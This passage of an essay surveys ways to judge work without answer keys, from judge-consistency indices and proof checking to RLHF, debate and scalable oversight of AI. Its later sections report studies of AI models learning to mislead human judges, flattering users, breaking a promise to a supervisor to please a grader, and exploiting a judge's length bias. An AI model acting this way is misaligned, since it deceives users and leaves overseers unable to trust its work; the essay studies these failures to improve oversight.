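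### Scoring a judge by repetition

The Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau index (CWS) applies a similar idea to people who give marks or estimates. A good judge should give different marks to different cases and similar marks to the same case on different occasions. The index is

CWS = discrimination / inconsistency.

Discrimination is the variance of the judge's average marks for the different cases, multiplied by the number of times the judge marked each case. Inconsistency is the average variance among repeated marks for the same case. The index is discrimination divided by inconsistency. If a critic marks three stories out of ten, twice each, and gives 3 and 4 to the first, 6 and 6 to the second, and 8 and 9 to the third, discrimination is 12.5, inconsistency is one third, and the index is 37.5. The many wine judges in Hodgson's study who gave the same wine very different scores would score low on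 the index.

*Criteria for performance evaluation* (Weiss, Brennan and colleagues, 2009) tested the CWS index on tasks with known answers. Twenty students did hard sums in their heads, and 12 experienced golfers putted at a target from nine spots. The students' ranking by CWS had a correlation of 0.46 with their ranking by accuracy. For the golfers the correlation was 0.68, even though CWS was calculated only from how far each ball rolled, without using the target's position. Comparing each person with the group's average answer worked better, with correlations of 0.70 and 0.89, but it would fail wherever most of the group shared a mistake.

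A high CWS score doesn't require much expertise. Pauley, O'Hare and Wiggins had pilots, student pilots and geography students rate the danger of flying in various weather conditions (*Measuring expertise in weather-related aeronautical risk perception*). The groups' scores did not differ significantly, and flight experience made no difference.

A constant bias doesn't affect the index. A critic who adds two points to every mark keeps the same differences between stories and between repeated marks, so the score is still 37.5. Reversing the marks doesn't change it either. A critic with exactly the opposite taste, who gives the three stories 8 and 7, 5 and 5, and 3 and 2, also scores 37.5, though at least one of the two critics has the order wrong. A critic who marked stories by their length could score higher than both. Weiss and colleagues accept that a high score is necessary for good judgment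 but not sufficient.

### What disagreement says about accuracy

If two people give different answers to a question with one right answer, at least one of them is wrong. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) uses this fact to put an upper bound on the accuracy of human annotators when nobody knows the right answers.

If two annotators are each right with probability *p*, they agree whenever both are right. As long as one being right doesn't make the other less likely to be right, both are right at least *p*² of the time, so they agree at least that often. Two such annotators who agree on 81% of cases therefore can't be right more than 90% of the time, since 0.9² = 0.81.

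For *K* annotators, let *p*ᵢ be the accuracy of annotator *i*, and *A*ᵢⱼ the rate at which *i* and *j* agree. Then

(average accuracy)² = (1/*K*²) ΣΣ *p*ᵢ*p*ⱼ ≤ (1/*K*²) ΣΣ *A*ᵢⱼ,

where the sums run over every pair, including each annotator paired with themselves. The square root of the right-hand side is an upper limit, *U*, on the annotators' average accuracy.

The lower limit on the machine's accuracy, *L*, is how often it agrees with the annotators' majority answer. When the majority is right, agreeing with it means being right. When the majority is wrong, Xu and colleagues assume that the machine is more likely to give the right answer than the majority's wrong one. *L* then counts no more of the machine's wrong answers as right than it counts right answers as wrong, so the machine's true accuracy is at least *L*. If *L* is greater than *U*, the machine is more accurate than the average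 annotator.

They applied this to 10,000 sentence pairs for which five annotators had judged whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. *U* was 90.4%, and a language model called SemBERT agreed with the majority on 91.9%. Xu and colleagues reported 99.99% confidence that SemBERT was better than the average annotator. However, they used a lower estimate of *U*, 87.9%, which leaves out the annotators' agreement with themselves and isn't a guaranteed limit when there are only five annotators. With 90.4%, their formula gives only about 71% confidence.

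The assumption about the machine is the weak point. A machine that always copied the majority would have an *L* of 100%, and the method would rate it superhuman if the annotators disagreed about anything. Both assumptions held when Xu and colleagues tested them on pictures in which people had to pick the most common colour or shape, but few people have firm misconceptions about how many triangles are in a picture. A machine trained on human labels may well learn the annotators' misconceptions, so the researchers recommend getting a small number of known answers where possible.

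Even a sound certificate shows only that the machine beats the average annotator, which is the weakest of Cunningham's four senses of "superhuman". The argument also holds only if each question has a single right answer. If critics disagree about a novel because their tastes differ, the formula wrongly counts their disagreement as error.

### Predicting what other people will say

In 2004 Drazen Prelec, a behavioural scientist at MIT, published a method that can favour a minority's answer. His "Bayesian truth serum" asks each person for an answer and for a prediction of how many others will give each answer. An answer scores well if it turns out to be more common than people predicted:

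score for an answer = ln(share who gave it / average predicted share),

where the average is a geometric mean. A second part of the score rewards accurate predictions.

For example, only 15% of Americans correctly said winter when asked Dunning's question about the season in which the Earth is closest to the Sun. Suppose they knew their answer was unusual and predicted that 20% would give it, while everyone else predicted 6%. The average prediction for winter is then about 7.2%, so winter scores ln(0.15/0.072) ≈ 0.74. The other answers together have an actual share of 85% and a predicted share of about 92%, which gives −0.08. The truth serum therefore favours the right answer, which a majority vote would miss.

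Prelec designed the score to reward honesty. People who hold an opinion tend to take it as a sign that others hold it too, so they expect it to be more common than the rest of the group predicts. So they should expect their honest answer to score best. The proof assumes a large group of people who start with the same beliefs and reason correctly from their own opinions. It doesn't guarantee that the highest-scoring answer is true. If 15% of readers wrongly believed that a famous poem was a forgery, and the rest underestimated their number as in the example, the forgery theory would score higher by the same arithmetic.

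Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted a related method for language models. Several models answer a question. A small model then estimates how likely one model's answer is, first without seeing another model's answer and then after seeing it. The second model's score is

ln P(first answer, given the second) − ln P(first answer).

If seeing the second answer raises the estimate from 25% to 50%, that answer scores ln 2, or about 0.69, while one that lowers the estimate from 25% to 10% scores −0.92. The idea is that honest, informative answers help predict other honest answers because they all depend on the same facts.

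Qiu and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters to give deceptive answers, then retrained it to prefer answers with high scores. The retraining undid most of the damage to its accuracy, although the predictor had only 135 million parameters. Asking a small model to judge the answers directly worked less well, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters. In separate tests, direct judges did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while the prediction method worked well against models more than 100 times larger than the predictor.

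That is an impressive result for a weak judge, but the method has gaps. The researchers proved that a model can't expect to gain by lying while the others are honest, but the proof doesn't cover models that lie together. Models with similar training could also make the same mistake without coordinating, and each mistaken answer would help predict the rest. An answer far better than all the others might score low, because a small predictor may not be able to use it to predict them. The test questions also had known answers, so the experiments don't show how well the method works on questions of taste.

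### Accepting what nobody can refute

One error can be much easier to check than a whole solution. A mathematician who couldn't follow a 50-page proof might still confirm that a particular step fails for the number 7. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Human Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts an answer as correct if no critic can establish a specific error in it.

In their test, one model wrote a mathematics question and its own answer. A second model could object to either, and the researchers dropped the question if the objection held up. Otherwise the second model gave its answer, and the first model could accept it or claim an error. A panel of other models ruled on each claim after a short debate, and people with advanced degrees decided cases that split the panel. Eight models each wrote one question on each of 44 topics, which produced 2,464 attempts by other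 models, and the human rulings took about 90 hours.

The researchers rated the models much as the Elo system rates chess players, treating each question as an opponent and its difficulty as the opponent's rating. The ratings predicted 92% of results they had not been fitted to, compared with 65% for a simple baseline, and correlated at 0.85 with scores on a mathematics competition. GPT-3.5, the weakest model, wrote a valid question with a correct answer on only 8 of the 44 topics. Yet the ranking hardly changed when weak models, including GPT-3.5, replaced people as judges of the disputes. This supports Leike's claim that evaluating is easier than producing, at least when the evaluator has to settle only one narrow point.

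However, the eight models ranged from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2, and such large differences in ability are easy to rank. The method also depends on the critics. In this test, an answer that its author wrongly accepted was never examined further, so a mistake that both models made would pass. Marro and colleagues acknowledge that later critics may refute an answer that current critics could not.

### When a computer can check every step

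Mathematical proofs can be checked without this dependence on critics. In the programming language Lean, an author writes a proof in enough detail for a fairly simple program, called a kernel, to confirm that each step follows from the ones before. The kernel doesn't need to be good at mathematics, and it can check a proof that no person could have found.

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeros of a function that encodes the distribution of prime numbers. Maier (2026) reports in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the release consisted of a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean code, with no paper to referee.

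A day later, the people who maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists what they had confirmed:

- The Lean statement of the hypothesis says what mathematicians mean by it.
- The code compiles without errors.
- The code proves exactly that statement.
- Several independently written checkers accept the proof.

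A computer can do the last three. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one independent checker checked the whole proof in under 28 minutes. The first takes people who know both Lean and number theory, because if someone had defined the function slightly wrongly, the computer would have certified a proof of something else. Their work was much easier here because the statement was already in Mathlib and specialists had vetted it. If an AI system announced a theorem in a field it had invented, it would have to supply its own definitions, and somebody would have to check that they meant what the system said they meant.

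Before the Riemann proof, OpenAI announced in September that it had solved the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) reported that the company had written out its results in Lean too.

A proof checker verifies proofs but does not assess whether a theorem matters. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, used a second kernel to check the 1,484,729 definitions and intermediate results on which Alpöge's five main theorems depend. The kernel accepted all of them, but its output does not show that the Riemann hypothesis is more interesting than the rest. Mathematicians could recognize the achievement at once because they had decided that the problem was important long before anyone solved it. They would not have that advantage with a theorem that nobody had thought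 to ask for.

Mathematicians can also be certain that a theorem is true without understanding why. Rubinstein, working with several AI models, began writing a human-readable guide to the proof. The November 22 version was 265 pages long and unfinished. It reduced the central inequality to 13 simpler claims but didn't fully prove any of them. A proof that mathematicians can't yet follow may contain ideas that will change their field, or it may be an enormous calculation from which they learn little. They can find out by studying it, as grandmasters studied AlphaZero's edge-pawn advances, and seeing whether it helps them prove other things.

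### Counting citations

Universities and funders often use citation counts as a proxy for a result's importance. These counts partly reflect usefulness, because researchers tend to cite work they use, but a useful result isn't necessarily a deep one. One of the most cited scientific papers ever, published in 1951, describes a way to measure the amount of protein in a sample. The method has saved thousands of laboratories a lot of trouble, but few scientists would call it one of the deepest discoveries of the century.

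Citations also take time to accumulate, and they aren't independent of one another. Researchers find papers through other papers' references, so an early lead in citations can grow, as early leads in downloads did in Salganik's music market. AI systems that write papers could worsen this, since they make citations almost effortless to produce.

For mathematics, a better count might be the number of other theorems that a result makes possible. Many papers prove something on the assumption that the Riemann hypothesis is true, so a proof of the hypothesis would establish those results too. If the proofs were written in Lean, a computer could trace these dependencies exactly, which would exclude citations made out of politeness or habit. People would still have to decide whether the dependent theorems were worth having.

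### Novels and strategies

In a novel, these methods mostly catch faults that have little to do with greatness. A critic can prove that a character's age is inconsistent, and any reader can confirm it. In *Don Quixote*, a thief steals Sancho Panza's donkey, and a little later Sancho is riding it again without explanation. A rule that accepted only books without provable errors would favor a competent thriller over *Don Quixote*. Marro and colleagues say it is an open question whether their method can work for creative writing, and they warn against using it where errors can't be proved in a way that a judge can check.

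A prize committee can learn more about its judges than about the books from the other methods. Weiss and colleagues say that CWS doesn't measure the quality of an artist's creation, but organizers could use it to find jurors who contradict themselves, if they could disguise a repeated story well enough. The truth serum was meant for subjective questions, so it could encourage jurors to report what they really think of a fashionable author, but an honest opinion can still be a poor one. The agreement bound and the proof checker can't be used here, because judging a novel involves neither a right answer nor a proof.

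These checks have more to work on in strategy. A government can ask an adviser for hundreds of related forecasts and look for contradictions, which takes hours, whereas the outcomes may not be known for decades. It can pay rival teams to find errors in a plan and have officials rule on each claim, such as that two operations need the same ships in the same week. Where analysts have to answer factual questions, such as whether a site is a missile base, their disagreements set an upper limit on their average accuracy. CWS suits repeated decisions, such as which of many loan applicants to accept, better than a choice that comes once in a generation.

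Some parts of a plan can even be proved. A computer can verify that a timetable will get enough fuel to the front by a given date if the trucks travel at the stated speed and the roads stay open, but it can't verify that the enemy won't attack the roads.

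## What if the performer learns to please the judge?

Checkmate doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, so a chess program can't win by pleasing a judge. But a novelist who knows what reviewers like can get better reviews without writing a better book. Developers train language models partly on people's ratings, so a judge's mistakes can shape the work the judge sees next.

### How a small bias becomes a habit

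The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses to the same request and choose the better one in each pair. Developers then fit another program, called a reward model, to those choices. It gives every response a score, *r*, and the gap between two scores predicts how often a judge would choose response A over response B:

*P*(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*ₐ − *r*ᵦ))).

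This is the Elo formula on a different scale, with responses in place of chess players. Finally, developers adjust the language model so that its responses score well. The objective that Huang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Superalignment of Superhuman Intelligence with Large Language Models*, give for this step amounts to making the following as large as possible:

average score − *β* × (distance from the original model).

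The distance measures how much training has changed the probabilities of the model's responses, and *β* sets the size of the penalty for changing them. People never see most of the responses the model generates at this stage, because the reward model scores them instead.

If the optimization works perfectly, it multiplies the original probability of each response by a factor proportional to e^(*r*/*β*). Suppose judges choose a flattering answer over an equally good plain one 60% of the time. The reward model learns a reward gap of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If *β* is 0.1, training multiplies the odds of flattery by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. A model that flattered people in 10% of its answers before training will do so in about 86% afterward, even though the judges only mildly preferred flattery.

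More comparisons would average out the noise in the judges' choices but would not remove this bias. Huang and colleagues point out that the standard method treats the reward model as if it came from perfect human preferences. That assumption fails when even experts can't tell which of two responses is better.

### More convincing but no more correct

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested the effect on human judges. They trained two small models, both now superseded. One answered questions about long passages and gave arguments for its answers, and the other wrote short programs. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer with the passage in front of them. Ten students who knew the programming language had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it. Both groups earned more for correct judgments, and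 nobody told them whether a response came from before or after the training.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Judges' error rate | Wrong responses that judges accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

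The responses were hardly more likely to be correct than before. In the first row, the readers ended up wrong about more than half the questions, which is worse than chance because each question had only two possible answers. They still used their full three minutes, so they had not become lazier. When Wen and colleagues trained the models on correct answers instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often. The flawed reward therefore seems to have caused the problem.

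The programming result is less direct evidence about human preferences, because no person chose between programs during training. The researchers rewarded programs for passing two simple tests, because they had noticed that the students relied on tests like these. Three minutes is also very little time for a passage of several thousand words, and judges who took longer might have done better.

Arguments for wrong answers became more consistent after training, and faulty programs became harder to read. Goldman warned novices that polish can pass for expertise, and a performer trained on judges' approval has practiced producing that polish. Judges should therefore give polish less weight and spend their time on claims they can check.

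### The update that users liked

OpenAI had a similar problem with ChatGPT, which hundreds of millions of people used. On April 25, 2025, it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

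OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Its automated tests looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The small number of users who tried the new model also seemed to like it.

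Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off. The company relied on the favourable numbers instead, which it later called the wrong decision. The testers' impression was the better guide, as Hume might have expected of practised judges, though one case can't show that it usually is. People could also recognize sycophancy once they had seen enough of it. If the testers had liked the new model as much as users did, nobody would have raised a doubt.

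### Finding out whom a model is trying to please

As long as a grader rewards good work, a model that aims to please the grader behaves just like one that aims to do good work. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to tell the two apart, using versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that aimed only at capability and included no safety training.

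The researchers made two copies of each version and trained both on thousands of invented news articles, memos and other documents. One copy learned that the automated grader rewarded finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other learned the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish only by breaking that promise. A model that follows its developers should break the promise more often when it believes the leadership wants the task finished. A model that follows the grader should show the opposite pattern.

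An early version of the model broke its promise 40% of the time when it believed the grader wanted the task finished, and 24% when it believed the grader wanted honesty. For a version from late in the run, the figures were 87% and 9%. The model's preference for the grader, measured as the gap between the two rates, grew from 16 percentage points to 78. Højmark and colleagues saw a similar trend when the invented preferences concerned trivial coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. The model's behavior in conflicts between other authorities, such as users and the leadership, changed much less.

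The trend was weak or uncertain on some of the coding tests, and it might differ in a model with safety training. To check the method, the researchers trained three other models, one to please the grader, one to please the leadership and one to please users. The method usually identified whom each model was trained to please, but in three of four tests it made the user-pleasing model look slightly more loyal to the grader.

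This approach doesn't require anyone to know which work is best, so researchers could try it on fiction. They could give two copies of a model opposite beliefs about what prize juries admire and compare the stories. Some difference would be acceptable, since human novelists also think about their readers. But if the model dropped every habit it believed juries disliked, its prizes would be better evidence of juries' tastes than of the quality of its writing.

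### Rubrics and AI judges for fiction

In 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, published a sample from a model he called good at creative writing. The essay *when llms can write fiction, how will we know?* argues that readers' votes can't settle whether he was right. The sample was metafiction (fiction about its own making), which the essayist had rarely read and usually disliked. Few people have good taste in every genre, and the experts have a stake in the verdict, since those who build language models want them to succeed and many writers want them to fail.

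The essay's alternative is a rubric that splits the judgment into narrow qualities experts have linked to good writing. An AI judge might score each quality without much taste of its own, and readers could look for stories that score well on the qualities they care about. This would make judging cheap enough for training. However, someone still has to choose the qualities, and *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) notes that rubrics often bring human experts back into a process meant to need fewer of them.

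A rubric that works well for judging existing stories can also become less reliable when a model is trained on it. Suppose a rubric scores imagery, dialogue and pace, but not whether the ending follows from the rest of the story. When people write without seeing the rubric, good endings may go with good dialogue, so the scores are a fair guide to overall quality. But a model trained on the rubric gets no reward for a good ending, and is rewarded for any change that improves the dialogue, even one that spoils the ending. Its scores keep rising but become a worse guide to the quality of its stories.

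Developers also cannot remove the bias by using a panel of AI judges. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, changed its verdict in 32% of comparisons when the two answers swapped places, while stronger models did so in 12% to 15%. When all the judges on a panel used the same model, their errors had correlations of at least 0.94 for the Qwen3 models and about 0.66 to 0.71 for the stronger ones. By the formula used earlier for generations of critics, even an unlimited panel using one of the stronger models would be worth only about one and a half independent judges. Mixing models from different companies did not make the errors independent either.

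### Supervising a stronger performer

Better training requires better judgments. Scalable oversight methods are meant to let weaker judges supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Researchers often test these methods by sandwiching, which uses a task on which a model knows more than a group of non-experts but less than a group of experts. The non-experts try to get good work out of the model without the experts' help. The experts then check the result and compare it with what the model does under their own supervision. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) built a research programme around this design and gave a first proof of concept. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies it to software, where users know roughly what they want but can't fully specify it or check the finished program.

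In debate, another such method, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a weaker judge picks one. Researchers hope that each system will expose the other's mistakes. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had models debate questions about science-fiction stories that the judges could not read. Software marked the quotations that came from the story, and the researchers told the judges to trust only those. In a comparison condition, the judge questioned a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

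| What the judge had | Human judges correct | AI judges correct |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question and two answers | 60% | 48% |
| One adviser | 78% | 54% |
| Two debaters | 88% | 76% |

Khan and colleagues also made the speakers more persuasive by generating many arguments and choosing the ones most likely to win over a judge. This made AI judges less accurate when they heard one adviser and more accurate when they heard two debaters. This is the study's most encouraging result, because it suggests that the pressure to please the judge can improve accuracy when an opponent is there to answer.

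The judges had a great advantage, though, because they could see quotations they knew to be genuine. Later experiments without a hidden text have had mixed results. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people about unfamiliar developments in science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Each person chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single adviser instead of a debate, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%.

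Debate clearly moved people toward the correct answers, but it did not make them good judges. Judging by the percentages, the debate condition had about 92 participants, so their 57.6% accuracy is only about one and a half standard errors above the 50% expected from guessing. Combining the answers of small groups, with more weight on confident members, raised accuracy to 65.3%.

Debate helped AI judges less reliably. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

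Elasky and colleagues offer an explanation for such differences. In their experiments, one model solved a programming or logic problem, another criticized the solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. Criticism helped in three of five combinations of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge treated the criticism as a claim to check. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked much less once it had a critic's opinion to summarize. Five combinations are too few to establish a rule, but checking a critic's claims is sensible for human judges as well.

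Debate may not be the best format for the weakest judges. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) found that these judges did 6.3% better on average when two AI advisers worked through their disagreement together than when the advisers debated. Stronger judges did slightly better with debate.

### Training with an opponent

In these experiments the debaters did not learn from the judge's verdicts. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) tested what happens when debaters do. They trained a model to solve competition-style mathematics problems, using a weaker model's verdicts as the reward. They had the correct answers but used them only to measure progress.

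When the judge saw only the solution, the model's rewards kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. In the debate version, the same model also learned to criticize solutions, and was rewarded more as a critic when the judge rejected them. Accuracy then peaked at 74.7%, against 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between those two. Accuracy also stayed near its peak as training continued. This matters more, because developers who don't have the correct answers can't tell when accuracy peaks and so don't know when to stop training.

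The benefit depended on strict rules. Without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won nearly every time, because the judge was biased toward length. Kenton and colleagues think models will exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. A 150-word limit worked, but it leaves little room to explain a subtle error.

Literary judging may be especially exposed to this problem, because readers usually choose between two texts. When the researchers had the judge choose between two solutions, it chose for reasons other than correctness, and the model learned to exploit the judge even faster than when it submitted only one.

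This work remains mostly experimental. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a leading AI company using such oversight methods in production.

### Success on questions that have answers

The researchers in each of these studies could report success because they had answers that the judge could not see. Khan and colleagues knew what happened in the stories, and Kenton and colleagues had an answer key. Nobody has a key for the best strategy toward a rival or the best novel of the decade. If a jury chose a novel after a debate between two machines, no one could calculate how often such juries are right. Sandwiching has the same limit, because it needs experts who are better than the model, and no expert is better than a superhuman performer.

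Judges can't easily make up for this by learning from experience whom to trust. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people discuss five reasoning questions with an AI adviser. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they came to follow an always-right adviser 67% of the time and an always-wrong one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the always-wrong adviser persuaded them 48% of the time and the always-right one 38%. Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success, and people who enjoy thinking hard were best at resisting. Five conversations are not many, but someone judging a hundred novels would still never be shown a correct answer.

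The best reply is that scientists often trust an instrument beyond the range where they have tested it, provided they understand why it works. The proposed mechanism for debate is that someone defending a wrong answer must eventually say something false or leave a gap, which an opponent can point out. The judge then has to settle only that narrow point, as the panels did in the mathematics test by Marro and colleagues. If debate works this way for stories, programs and mathematics, it should also work for questions without an answer key, as long as the same mechanism operates there.

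Researchers can partly test whether debate helps officials find errors in a military plan that nobody knows how to grade. They could secretly add errors to the plan, such as a wrong distance between two ports. If debate helps officials find many of these, it probably helps them find similar errors that nobody planted. But people can plant only errors that they understand, and a superhuman planner's mistakes may be of a different kind.

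The reply also depends on truth being easier to defend than falsehood, and the evidence for this is mixed. Khan's debaters did better when they argued for the correct answer, and this advantage grew with their skill. In Jones's experiments, advisers arguing for the truth had an advantage only when participants were already very confident in their own answers, though there was no opponent to expose false claims. When Carro and colleagues had panels of identical AI judges discuss a debate, outnumbered judges were more likely to abandon a right answer than to correct a wrong one. The opposite was true of panels made up of different models.

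An argument about a strategy can at least be largely about facts, such as how much fuel a fleet needs. For a novel, an AI critic could point out details that the judge had missed, as Xiu does in Nguyen's example. The judge can confirm that an image in the last chapter echoes one in the first but, like the key in Hume's cask, this shows only that something is there. Two debaters could agree about every word on the page and still disagree about whether the echo makes the book better. The judge's taste would then decide, and debaters in training would learn that taste.
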